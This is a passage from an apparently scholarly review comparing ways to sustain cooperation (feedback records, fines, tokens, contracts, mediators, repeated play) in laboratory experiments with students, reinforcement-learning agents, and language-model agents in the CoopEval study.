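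Records have a clearer benefit when only one side can cheat. In an online sale, the buyer pays first and the seller then decides whether to ship. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms*, compared three laboratory markets of this kind. In the first, strangers traded without feedback. In the second, strangers could see feedback about a seller's past conduct, and in the third, the same people traded repeatedly. Comparing the first two markets isolates the effect of information, and comparing the last two shows the added effect of keeping the same partner.

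Feedback substantially improved the efficiency of trade among strangers. But a buyer who takes a chance on an unknown seller produces information that mostly helps other buyers, so each buyer has too little reason to take the risk. The partners market did not have this problem, because buyers kept trading with the same seller and so benefited from what they learned.

The advantage of partners is surprising in theory. *The Interplay between Competition and Feedback in Online Trading Networks* (2007) points out that buyers with the same information can follow the same strategy in partner and stranger markets. Refusing to buy from a seller who cheated someone else should deter cheating as effectively as refusing to buy from one who cheated you. Yet when there was little competition, partners completed substantially more trades than strangers did. The difference largely disappeared in laboratory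 markets where sellers competed, because the pattern of who bought from whom was then much the same in both kinds of market.

A buyer can refuse a bad seller without cheating anyone, so he doesn't get a bad mark on his own record, unlike a player who defects against a cheater in a prisoner's dilemma with records. This may be why feedback worked well in these markets while information about past actions did so little to increase cooperation among Duffy and Ochs's students.

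### Students, small stakes and short sessions

The Pittsburgh students had little money at stake. Including $5 for turning up, those in fixed pairs earned $18.64 on average and those paired at random within groups of 14 earned $14.86. Multiplying every payoff by a thousand would not change the conditions for equilibrium, which depend on ratios between payoffs, but it might well change how people behave. Someone who risks 10 cents on a stranger out of curiosity may be less willing to risk $100.

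Session length matters more for some results than for others. Duffy and Ochs's strangers were close to universal defection after about ninety minutes, so there is little reason to think another hour would have made them cooperate more. Cooperation in Camera and Casari's small groups was still rising after five games, so the level it would eventually have reached is unknown.

Students at two American universities are also a narrow sample. The comparisons between treatments are more trustworthy than the levels of cooperation, because each experiment drew its treatments from the same student body. Duffy and Ochs's willing students were waiting for enough others to cooperate. A population with more willing people might reach that number, and cooperation could then survive under the same rules as in Pittsburgh, where it failed.

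These experiments also leave out several difficulties that matter in theory. The computer decided when partners separated, so nobody could cheat and then leave. It also recorded every action correctly. Players could not take a new name, erase an entry from their record or fail despite honest effort. Fudenberg and Wolitzky predict that such failures hurt communities more than fixed pairs, so the advantage of a lasting partner could be larger outside the laboratory.

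### Fines, payments and tokens

Camera and Casari's fines come closer to the idea behind a contract, because they change what a player earns within a single meeting. After seeing the partner's action, a student could pay 5 points to reduce the partner's earnings by 10. A self-interested student would never do this to a stranger, because it reduces her own earnings and nobody outside the pair sees it.

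Cooperators fined 58% of the defectors they met. Defecting against a cooperator gained a player 5 points but led to fines of 5.8 points on average, so it left the player worse off on average even in that round. Defectors rarely fined each other, so a player who met a defector still did better by defecting. The fines therefore had much the same effect as a contract whose payment is too small to make cooperation dominant.

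Fines also limited the damage to innocent people. Cooperators who met a defector and fined him cooperated in the next round 76% of the time, compared with 47% for those who did not fine him. Fining may not have caused all of this difference, because more forgiving students may have preferred fines. Still, Camera and Casari think that fines helped mainly by keeping victims from defecting on others. Defectors changed less, with about 35% of those fined by a cooperator cooperating in the next round, compared with 24% of those who escaped a fine.

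Fines are wasteful because each one destroys 15 points, 5 from the person who imposes it and 10 from the person fined. This is why the groups with fines cooperated 74% of the time but scored only 65. Under a contract, the defector's payment would go to the victim, so the pair would lose nothing overall. But nobody has to agree to a fine in advance, and no court has to collect it. Fines do depend on people being willing to give up points to punish a stranger, which purely self-interested players would not do.

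In an experiment by Charness, Frechette and Qin, each player first made a binding promise to pay the other a chosen amount for cooperating. The two then played a prisoner's dilemma knowing both amounts. Cooperation was much more common than without such payments, especially when the two amounts were equal. The theory of side payments gives no special role to equal amounts. They may have helped because both players could see them as fair, or because they made it easier to guess what the other would do.

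In *Cooperation among strangers with and without a monetary system*, Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2020) gave people tokens with no value of their own, which they could offer in exchange for a stranger's help. Players began using the tokens as money without being told to, and this increased cooperation. In theory, the tokens should have been unnecessary, because the fear of contagion, in which one refusal to help spreads through the group, can sustain cooperation among strangers. The result suggests that contagion works less well in practice.

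A token needs less enforcement than a promise, because the helper can receive it on the spot. She also doesn't have to look up anyone's past or judge whether a defection was justified. But the token is valuable to her only if a stranger will later accept it. It therefore still depends on future interactions, unlike a contract that pays in money people already value, though these interactions are with the whole group instead of one partner.

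## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents

Reinforcement learning agents start without the habits and expectations that people bring to a laboratory from years of dealing with others. An agent begins by acting more or less at random and learns to repeat whatever brings the most reward. Researchers can use these agents to study what the incentives alone produce, and can replace an agent's partner while holding everything else fixed. Most of this research dates from 2018 to 2023 and uses small networks that learn simple games from scratch.

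### Why independent learners defect

Suppose Row cooperates with probability *p* and Column with probability *q* in the original payoff table. Row's expected payoff is 1 + 2*q* − *p*, so lowering *p* always raises it. A policy-gradient algorithm, the usual method in these studies, estimates how an agent's payoff changes with its policy and moves the policy a small step in the direction that increases the payoff. For Row, that always means cooperating less, and the same is true for Column. If both start by cooperating half the time, their average payoff falls from 1.5 to 1, even though each player's steps would have raised that player's payoff if the other's policy had stayed the same.

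Ivanov and colleagues trained two agents separately on a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. By the end, one cooperated with probability 0.004 and the other with probability 0.001.

Repeating the game makes cooperation an equilibrium, but learners may not find it. Two agents that act at random ignore each other's past moves, so defecting gains 1 a round and loses nothing later. They can settle on defection before either has learned to deter it by retaliating. Similarly, a good record brings an agent no benefit until other agents have learned to treat that agent better.

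### Learners that anticipate each other

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and co-authors proposed a way around this, called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. A LOLA agent predicts how its partner's policy will change after the next round of learning and takes into account how its own policy affects that change, whereas an ordinary learner treats its partner's policy as fixed.

Suppose Row cooperates with probability *a* after Column has cooperated and *b* after Column has defected. At δ = 0.8, Column earns more by cooperating if *a* − *b* is more than 0.625, the gap that left players indifferent in Takahashi's equilibrium. An ordinary learner in Row's place lowers both *a* and *b*, because that earns more against Column's current strategy. A LOLA agent also considers the benefit of widening the gap between *a* and *b*, since Column will learn to cooperate if the gap is wide enough.

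LOLA agents can learn tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but Ivanov and colleagues list several limitations. LOLA works only with two players, needs to know how the game responds to their actions, and assumes that the partner learns by following gradients. It also needs access to the partner's parameters, and performs worse if it estimates them from the partner's behaviour instead. Modified versions from 2022 also work by shaping how the partner learns.

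LOLA is therefore poorly suited to settings where partners change. Teaching a partner to cooperate is worthwhile only if the partner is still learning and stays long enough for the teacher to benefit. If Column leaves after learning to cooperate, someone else benefits from his cooperation.

### When a learned convention meets a stranger

Even with the right incentives, agents may have learned habits that work only with each other. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained groups of seven agents that shared part of their rewards in Clean Up, the world where apples grow only if the river is clean. In one group, an agent became a full-time cleaner that harvested no apples and earned only its share of what the others harvested.

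Suppose, in a simplified version where one cleaner is enough, that many groups have each settled on one agent that always cleans and six that always harvest. If new groups of seven are drawn at random from all these agents, about 34% will have no cleaner, so no apples will grow. Another 26% will have more cleaners than they need, and only 40% will have the division of labour that every agent learned. Even if the agreement to share rewards applied in all of these groups, most would still have either no cleaner or too many.

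Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) designed a set of tests for this problem in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Developers can train their agents together in a simulated world for as long as they like. The test then places these agents in the same world with a background population, a set of agents that the researchers trained separately and that the tested agents did not encounter in training. The tested agents cannot learn during the test. Their score is their average reward, excluding the background agents' rewards.

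The suite has more than 80 such tests, with two to sixteen players, and includes Clean Up and a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In some tests, the familiar agents are in the majority, which shows whether their cooperation continues when a few strangers join. In others, they are in the minority and have to learn the strangers' conventions. Another test fills every place with copies of a single agent, so seven copies of the full-time cleaner would keep the river clean but harvest no apples.

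Leibo and colleagues drew each tested agent independently, to deliberately penalise groups that depend on a fixed division of labour. They found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped worse with unfamiliar situations than agents trained on their own rewards, probably because agents with a common goal never meet anyone who exploits them during training. This supports the objection that training on group reward makes the setting more cooperative but not the agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept the rule that tested agents must never have met the background population.

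### Learning to propose and accept contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues have the agents negotiate at the start of the game. One agent, fixed in advance, proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. The contract sets a transfer for each state of the game and each combination of actions, and can also include a payment on signing.

They prove that if the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts and everyone can observe the full state of the game, every subgame perfect equilibrium achieves the highest possible total reward.

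The original payoff table illustrates the proof. Column earns 1 without a contract, so he will reject any contract that leaves him with less. The pair can earn at most 4, so Row, the proposer, can get at most 3. She can get 3 with a contract that imposes a ruinous penalty for defecting and requires Column to pay her 1 on signing. Column then earns 1 whether he signs or not. If he refused, Row could offer him slightly more than 1, but a smaller offer above 1 would always work too, so she would have no best proposal. In equilibrium, then, Column must sign, and Row takes the entire gain.

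This seems to contradict the finding of Tewolde and colleagues that universal defection remains an equilibrium under contracts, but agents vote differently in the two cases. The proof assumes that agents accept a contract if they would be better off under it, whereas in the defection equilibrium each agent rejects the contract because it expects another agent to reject it.

The theorem also requires that the same agent keep the right to propose contracts throughout the game. If that right can pass to another agent, some equilibria are inefficient, because an agent may use its turn to steer the game towards a state where it can demand more later. Taking turns to propose can even out payoffs across separate meetings, but it can reduce the total payoff within one long game.

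### Training the negotiators

Agents that learn to play, propose and vote at the same time can easily give up on a good contract. Early in training, the agents haven't learned how to respond to being paid for cleaning, so an offer to pay produces few extra apples and the proposer stops making it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore divide training into two phases, in a method they call Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA). In the first phase, the algorithm imposes contracts at random, and the agents learn how to play under each contract and how much they earn from it. In the second, their play stays fixed while they learn which contracts to propose and accept.

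The second phase departs from the theory in one respect. To help the agents explore, only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer vote on each proposal. In a group of eight, the other five have no vote, which makes agreement easier to reach than if everyone had a veto.

The main experiments used five games, each with two, four and eight agents:

| Game | The dilemma | What the contract sets |
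|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting earns more | A fine for defecting |
| Public goods | Investments grow by 20%, but everyone shares the return | A charge on whatever an agent does not invest |
| Harvest | Apples grow back faster where more are left | A fine for picking apples where few are left |
| Cleanup | Cleaning the river earns nothing | A payment for each piece of waste removed |
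| Emergency Merge | Cars hold up an ambulance | A payment from the ambulance to cars that stay behind it |

As Ivanov and colleagues point out, the agents had to learn only the size of the payment, because the researchers had already decided what it was for. In Cleanup, for example, the agents could choose to pay between 0 and 0.2 apples for each piece of waste removed, but they didn't have to discover that cleaning was worth paying for. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what to pay for will be harder in environments where the cause of the problem is less obvious.

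The experiments compared contracts with three alternatives. In one, the agents trained separately and could not make payments. In another, they could give each other gifts during play, without any commitment. In the third, a single controller chose every agent's action to maximise the total reward.

Contracts did much better than separate training or gifts in nearly every game. A selfish agent has no reason to make a gift once its partner has acted, so the partner can't count on one. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total in groups of all three sizes, even without MOCA. In the larger versions of Harvest and Cleanup, ordinary training was not enough, but agents trained with MOCA matched or outperformed the single controller. In the public goods game, however, MOCA did worse than ordinary training with contracts. In Harvest with two agents, separate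 training worked best because there were enough apples for both.

A method can outperform the single controller and still score well below the best possible. The controller often learns badly because the number of combined actions it has to choose from grows exponentially with the number of agents.

The totals in the larger prisoner's dilemmas are also weak evidence of cooperation, because a group in which almost everyone defects could earn nearly the maximum. With two agents, the payoffs are those of the original table. With eight, each agent earns 8 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect, but in any mixed outcome every defector earns 9 and every cooperator earns 0. One cooperator and seven defectors thus earn a total of 63, while eight cooperators earn 64. At the largest fine the contract allows, 8, the outcome with one cooperator is an equilibrium, because the fines compensate the cooperator.

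### Training a mediator alongside the agents

Ivanov and colleagues let a mediator learn its plan while the agents learn whether to delegate to it. The mediator's reward is the sum of the rewards of the agents that delegate. The researchers call a mediator with only this objective a naive mediator.

A naive mediator was enough to produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents learned to delegate about 96% of the time. When both delegated, the mediator cooperated on behalf of each with probability 0.98, and when only one did, it cooperated about 1% of the time. The mediator learned this policy without being programmed to follow it. Defecting for a lone delegator is the best it can do for that agent, and it also deters the other agent from playing without the mediator.

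With three agents, the two aims no longer coincide. In the public goods game, contributions double and are then split equally among all three agents. If two agents delegate, the mediator contributes for both, because each then gains 1/3. The third agent gains 4/3 by staying out and only 1 by joining, so it stays out. In training, the agents delegated 66% of the time, close to the two-thirds expected if one agent in three stays out.

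To prevent this, Ivanov and colleagues impose two constraints on the mediator. Agents that delegate must expect to earn at least as much as they would by staying out, and agents that stay out must expect to earn no more than they would by delegating. Both constraints apply on average over the groups that might form, because agents decide before they know who else will delegate.

The algorithm enforces the constraints by changing what the mediator maximises. When it acts for agent *i*, its objective is

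(total reward of those who delegated) + λ*ᵢ* × (reward of agent *i*) − (weighted rewards of those who stayed out).

The weight λ*ᵢ* rises if agent *i* would do better by not delegating, so the mediator gives more weight to that agent's reward. The weight on the reward of an agent that hasn't delegated rises if that agent is doing better than it would by delegating. The mediator then cooperates less often until that agent delegates. These weights fall again once the agents have enough incentive to delegate.

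In the three-agent game, the mediator's best plan when two agents delegate is to contribute with probability 0.75. The third agent then expects to gain 0.75 × 4/3 = 1 by staying out, the same as by joining. The mediator learned a probability of 0.77. Under this plan, the two delegators still gain something when the third agent stays out, whereas they would gain nothing if the mediator refused to contribute unless everyone joined.

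Ivanov and colleagues also tried larger groups. These are the normalised scores:

| | 3 agents | 10 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Naive mediator | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Constrained mediator | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The naive mediator fails in the larger groups because each unit contributed returns only 0.2 to each agent. Contributing benefits the delegating agents only once at least six have delegated, so an agent that delegates before then gains nothing. With the constraints, more than 90% of agents delegated in groups of every size.

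The constraints also protect an agent that the mediator might otherwise sacrifice. In another game, the second agent can give up its whole payoff so the first earns 5, while mutual cooperation earns them 2 each and mutual defection 1 each. The naive mediator chose the sacrifice most of the time because it gives the highest total payoff, and the second agent almost never delegated. The constrained mediator chose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice about 40%, and both agents delegated in at least 98% of games. They earned about 4.35 in total, close to 4.5, the most any mediator could achieve while keeping the second agent willing to delegate.

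### Longer commitments

Mediators became more effective when agents had to delegate for several steps at a time. Ivanov and colleagues show this with a two-step game in which mutual defection earns nothing, while mutual cooperation gives the first agent −1 in the first step and 2 in the second. When the first agent could decide separately at each step, it delegated 1% of the time in the first step. When it had to decide once for both steps, it delegated 99% of the time, because mutual cooperation would earn it 1 overall.

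The effect was just as large in a public goods game with ten rounds and three agents. A constrained mediator scored 0.48 when agents could leave after every round and 0.99 when they committed for all ten. Even the naive mediator scored 0.96 with the longer commitment.

However, this makes cooperation depend partly on a lasting partner again. In the two-step game, the first agent accepts a loss because the second step will make up for it. If its partner might leave after the first step and the replacement might not delegate, the first agent has less reason to accept the loss. Agents avoid this risk if they delegate to the mediator for only one meeting at a time, but the mediator can then arrange fewer kinds of cooperation.

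### Avoiding punishment

Punishing mediators are also impractical with learning agents. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* compares a mediator that punishes any agent that doesn't delegate to it with a Pareto mediator, which only makes changes that leave no delegator worse off. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, both mediators cooperate if both agents delegate. The agents learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time, and their rewards rose well above those in the original game. They never learned to delegate to the punishing mediator, because an agent that delegated during exploration usually found that the other had not, and the punishment hurt both. In a simulation of restaurant bookings, agents whose tastes the Pareto mediator mispredicted could keep their own choices, and they did better than under a central planner that used the same predictions.

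### Sharing rewards

Willis and colleagues show that when agents share their rewards instead of paying for particular actions, the amount they need to share depends on who affects whom. Suppose three players sit in a circle, and each can either take 1 for himself or give 3 to the next player. If they must divide whatever they share equally among the others, cooperation is dominant only if each keeps no more than 60% of his reward. If each can share only with the player whose action affects him, he can keep up to 75%. This second arrangement has to change whenever the players change seats, which equal division avoids.

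The follow-up by Willis and colleagues tested equal sharing with learning agents in two larger worlds. They trained seven agents without sharing, then gradually reduced the proportion of its rewards that each agent kept. In Commons Harvest, where a patch of apples never grows back once someone has picked the last one, the agents at first stripped every patch. They still did poorly when they kept 33% of their rewards, with an average total of 295 apples, but at 29% the total rose to 540. In Clean Up, the threshold was between 25% and 29%. These estimates come from five training runs for each world, so the figures may shift with more training.

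Sharing did not help in a third environment, where agents eat different kinds of mushrooms, because that environment was not a social dilemma. Eating the mushrooms that benefit everyone also makes more of them grow, so even a selfish agent gains in the long run. Agents that trained in a full group from the start did not learn this and ate the mushrooms that benefit only the eater. Those that trained first alone and then in gradually larger groups found the better policy without any sharing. Low cooperation can therefore mean that agents have failed to learn what is in their own interest, which is not a problem that a contract is meant to solve.

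### Strangers under a contract

None of these studies of contracts and mediators tested whether trained agents still cooperate with co-players from outside their training while the contract or mediator is in place. Ivanov and colleagues argue that their mediator should withstand rare defectors, because it learns what to do for every possible group of delegators, not just the group that includes every agent. That expectation is reasonable, but they did not test it with unfamiliar agents.

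Willis and colleagues came closest to testing this. To check that their worlds were social dilemmas, they mixed agents that had learned to cooperate under reward sharing with selfish agents trained separately. In Commons Harvest, total reward rose each time a cooperative agent replaced a selfish one, so restraint still helped the group even though the agents hadn't all trained together. But a selfish agent always earned more than a cooperative one would have in its place. These were the original game's rewards, before any sharing, so the result doesn't show whether cooperating would have earned an agent more with sharing in force.

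In games with a single move, a contract that makes cooperation dominant should keep working when partners change, because each agent does best to cooperate with anyone who signs. Willis and colleagues want agreements that new groups of agents can use immediately, and their mathematics supports this for such games. In a world like Cleanup, however, a contract can make cleaning worthwhile without determining which agents should clean. An agent that learned to harvest while others cleaned may keep harvesting with new partners, even if it would now earn more by cleaning.

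Negotiation could fail too. Suppose one proposer has trained with agents that accept 0.05 apples for each piece of waste they clean up, while a newcomer has trained with a more generous proposer and learned to reject anything below 0.1. Both would gain from a contract at either rate, but the newcomer rejects the offer and nobody cleans. Delegating to a mediator is simpler because the agents don't have to agree on a payment and the mediator can assign the tasks. Mediators may therefore have an advantage among strangers, provided the newcomers have learned to delegate.

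Researchers could test this with existing methods. They could train several groups separately under the same contract rules or the same mediator, swap some members between groups, and measure how often the new groups reach an agreement and how much they earn under it. Repeating the test without contracts or a mediator would show how much of the loss from swapping comes from unfamiliar habits and how much from the contract or mediator itself.

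## A direct comparison with language-model agents

Researchers usually build a reinforcement learner for one remedy, so an agent that has learned to delegate to a mediator can't sign a contract or look up a record. A language model can play under any rules that fit in its prompt, so Tewolde and colleagues could keep the players and games the same in CoopEval and change only the remedy. They believe this is the first such comparison.

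### The players and the games

They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o (the oldest model, from May 2024), Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash with and without its reasoning mode. They prompted each model to maximise its own points, labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on, and did not name the game. The model gave a probability for each action, and a program drew the move from those probabilities. Co-players saw only the move, so they could not tell a deliberate defection from one drawn at a 10% probability.

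The games include the prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs and the three-player public goods game. In the trust game, an investor and a partner move at the same time. If she invests and he shares the returns, they earn 10 each. If she invests and he keeps everything, she earns 0 and he earns 20. If she doesn't invest, she earns 6 and he earns 2 if he had chosen to share, and they earn 4 each if he had not.

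In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise, the seller who named the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns it minus 2. If both name 5, they earn 5 each, but either could name 4 and earn 6. The other then has a reason to name 3, and the same reasoning continues until both name 2.

Tewolde and colleagues added the stag hunt as a check. In this game, the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate, so it isn't a social dilemma. A player defects only if she doubts that the other will cooperate.

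### The remedies as the models saw them

In repeated play, the prompt stated an 80% chance of another round and listed the last three rounds. The program always ran 15 rounds and weighted each by the chance that a game with an 80% chance of continuing after each round would have reached it. The first round therefore counts for about a fifth of the score, and the first three for half.

In both reputation conditions, agents met new, randomly drawn co-players each round. Under Reputation−, the prompt listed the co-player's matches from the previous three rounds. Under Reputation+, it also listed the matches of the co-player's earlier partners, their partners, and so on, within the same three rounds.

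Each mediator or contract applied to a single game. Each model first proposed a mediator or a contract, and the models then approved as many of the proposals as they liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. A mediator's plan gave one action for each possible number of players who delegated to it, and the mediator had to play that action for all of them. A contract set a payment for each action, which a player who chose that action would either collect from the others or pay to them. The contract took effect only if everyone signed.

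Every combination of models played every game three times under each remedy, except in the tests with records, which needed a changing pool of co-players. The experiment produced more than 50,000 decisions.

### What the scores measure

The first five columns below give normalised scores. The per-game figures are rescaled from the published payoffs. The average excludes the stag hunt, whose column is in points, where full cooperation scores 5.

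| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 3.67 |
| Repeated play | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 4.79 |
| Reputation− | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | 4.96 |
| Reputation+ | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | 4.89 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 4.71 |
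| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 4.33 |

Without a remedy, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its unit in about 80% of cases.

The average combines scores that measure different things. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the score is the share of cooperative moves. In the traveler's dilemma, it depends only on the lower of the two prices, so a low price from one seller is enough to lower it. The score for repeated play in that game, 0.36, is what two sellers would get if each independently named 5 in 60% of rounds and 2 in the rest.

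In the trust game, the pair earns 20 in total if the investor invests, whether her partner shares or keeps everything, and 8 if she doesn't. The score therefore depends only on how often investors invest. The trust game is the only one of the four dilemmas in which repeated play scored higher than both mediators and contracts. Investors were more willing to invest in a lasting partner, but the score doesn't measure whether those partners were more honest.

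Contracts' lead over mediators comes almost entirely from the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the scores correspond to 182 cooperative moves out of 216 with contracts and 180 with mediators. In the trust game, mediators were slightly ahead, with 87 investments in 108 games compared with 84 with contracts.

### Bad starts in repeated play

Incentives alone don't explain why repeated play worked in some games and failed in others. The grim-trigger calculation gives the lowest δ at which cooperation pays in each:

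| | Lowest δ | Score at δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Public goods | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Trust game | 0.63 | 0.89 |

In the traveler's dilemma, a seller who undercuts a price of 5 gains 1 point and then loses 3 in every later round, so it should be the easiest of the four games to cooperate in. Defecting is more tempting in the trust game, where a partner who keeps everything gains 10 points and then loses 6 in every later round, but the models scored much higher there.

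Some of the failures to cooperate began in the first round. Tewolde and colleagues report that GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often opened the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game by defecting, even though their partners would not change. Three quarters of the pairs and seven eighths of the groups of three included at least one of these models. Changing partners did not cause these failures. In the prisoner's dilemma the models defected less in the first round, perhaps because its payoffs are common in their training text.

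### Records and unreliable partners

Reputation− scored below repeated play in all four dilemmas, by 0.16 to 0.36. The three repeats of each test agreed closely enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Duffy and Ochs found the same order among their students.

In the stag hunt, however, the models did slightly better with changing partners and records than with fixed partners. They could cooperate with strangers when nobody had anything to gain by defecting. Even the long records of Reputation+ did no harm there, so prompt length can't be the whole problem.

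The models used records mainly to punish. They defected 80% to 100% of the time when a co-player had defected in the previous round. But they were less willing to cooperate with a player who had just cooperated than with one who had no history, so players gained little from having cooperated.

Changing partners also lets a few unreliable players do more damage. Suppose half the players are reliable and half are not, and all of them defect 90% of the time against anyone who defected last round. Against someone who cooperated, reliable players always cooperate, while unreliable ones defect 40% of the time. (These rates are invented, apart from the 90%, which is in the range that Tewolde and colleagues observed.) In the long run, the reliable players behave as follows:

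- In fixed pairs, two reliable players never defect against each other. One with an unreliable partner defects about 65% of the time, so reliable players as a group defect 33% of the time.
- In a pool where partners change every round, they defect 60% of the time, because every player keeps meeting people who have recently defected.

In this example the damage spreads, as in Fudenberg and Wolitzky's model of failed partnerships, even though nobody follows a different rule in the pool. Tewolde and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a few uncooperative players may spoil interactions for everybody.

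GPT-5.2 sorted the models' written justifications for their choices into 15 categories. Self-interest and equilibrium reasoning were the most common under every remedy. Uncertainty about the other players appeared in 58% of decisions with records, far more than elsewhere. Reciprocity appeared occasionally in repeated play, mostly from Claude and the reasoning version of Gemini, but not with records. These labels are only indirect evidence of why the models chose as they did. The models were prompted to maximise their own points, which makes talk of self-interest more likely, and what a model writes before a decision may not be what produced it.

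### Does more information make things worse?

Reputation+ gives players the information they need to apply the standing rule, which excuses justified defections, but it scored below Reputation−. Tewolde suggests that the extra information may become clutter. He also notes that the agents had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting the records.

The experiment also cut off the records after a few rounds. Tewolde and colleagues' proof for the standing rule does not cover truncated records, so only their weaker result about Nash equilibrium applies.

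They reran the prisoner's dilemma with different lengths of history and different values of δ. These are the normalised scores:

| | Repeated play | Reputation− | Reputation+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of history, δ = 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Three rounds, δ = 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Three rounds, δ = 0.8 (main experiment) | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Three rounds, δ = 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
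| Four rounds, δ = 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Reputation+ did better than Reputation− in two of the five settings, so this game gives little reason to think the extra information hurts. The trust game gives stronger evidence that it does, with 0.43 for Reputation+ and 0.67 for Reputation−.

Repeated play scored lowest in the setting used in the main experiment. In the other four settings it scored between 0.84 and 0.86, as high as contracts. The small advantage of contracts over repeated play in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore be due to the choice of setting. The gap between repeated play and records is large in every row.

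Tewolde and colleagues find it counterintuitive that records worked better at a lower δ, since a shorter future gives players less reason to protect their reputation. Part of the effect may come from how they calculate the score. The first round makes up about 30% of the score at δ = 0.7 but little more than 10% at δ = 0.9, and the models were most willing to cooperate with partners who had no history. If 80% cooperated in the first round and 30% afterwards at both values of δ, the score would still fall from about 0.45 to 0.35 as δ rose from 0.7 to 0.9.

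Scores were also higher with shorter histories under both kinds of record. Tewolde and colleagues think the models may handle long histories badly, and cite *The Memory Curse* (2026). But some results look erratic. Under Reputation+, Gemini without reasoning scored 0.89 with two rounds of history, 0.09 with three and 0.80 with four. Three repeats are too few to say much about such differences in a single model.

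### Writing a good mediator or contract

Only one of the four possible plans for a mediator works in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game and the trust game, the models' proposals made joint delegation an equilibrium 80% to 89% of the time. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two dilemmas, mostly because of poor proposals from GPT-4o and, depending on the game, Qwen3-30B or GPT-5.2.

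The main difficulty in writing a contract is making the payment large enough. In the public goods game, the smallest whole-number payment is sufficient, and 94% of proposals made contributing weakly dominant. In the prisoner's dilemma, the figure was 81%. In the trust game, where the payment must be much larger, Claude proposed a sufficient contract 83% of the time, and the other models did so between 50% and 67% of the time. In the traveler's dilemma, a bonus of 1 for naming 5 stops either seller from undercutting the other, but a bonus of 3 is needed to make 5 the best choice against every price. Claude's contracts usually prevented undercutting but did not make 5 the best choice against every price.

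Voting reduced the harm from bad proposals. In most combinations of game and remedy, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time, so one good designer was often enough. Players signed the winning contract even more often.

The weaker models had more trouble delegating. GPT-4o sometimes recognised in its reasoning that delegating was the best option and then randomised anyway, to "stay unpredictable". One player who doesn't delegate can deprive a whole public goods group of a mediator's benefits, and GPT-4o was in 42% of the groups. With a contract, the other two players still do best to contribute, whatever the third does. This probably explains much of contracts' lead in the public goods game. It also suggests a practical reason to prefer contracts when some partners are unreliable.

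### When a contract hurts someone who signs

Claude averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game with contracts, less than the 1.04 it earned with no remedy. This was the only case in the four dilemmas where a model with a mediator or a contract averaged less than everyone earns when all defect. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that everyone earns when all contribute, so it must have gained from the contract payments. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

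A single bad repeat could account for Claude's losses. Two repeats averaging 1.47 and one averaging −0.40 would produce the published mean and margin of error. But the rules of the experiment make large losses easy, because they set no limit on payments and treat every player as able to pay. A signed contract in one of the sample prompts awards 18 points for cooperating and charges 3 for defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defected once against a cooperator under this contract would score −18. Outside a simulation, many people could not pay such a sum, and others would refuse to sign.

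Even without such accidents, contracts divided the gains less evenly than repeated play did. Averaged over the four dilemmas, the models scored between 0.45 and 1.14 with contracts and between 0.50 and 0.65 in repeated play. A designer who cares about the worst-off player might therefore not choose the remedy with the highest average.

### Selection among the models

The averages so far give each configuration the same weight, so a third of the population is Gemini 3 Flash. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated selection, with 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics that started from equal shares. The average scores changed as follows:

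| | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repeated play | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a remedy, selection removed the cooperative players, mainly GPT-4o, but with one it removed players that defected or handled the rules badly. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B did well at first but lost its advantage as the population changed.

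Contracts beat repeated play by 0.21 in the mixed population but by less than 0.01 after selection, so their advantage comes from coping with partners who play badly. If a population has lost such players and pairs stay together, a contract can improve outcomes only slightly.

The simulation reuses the payoffs from the original matches, which had three repeats each, so luck can help decide which models take over. A population that began with mostly unreliable models might also reach a different outcome, since grim trigger spreads only if enough partners already use it.

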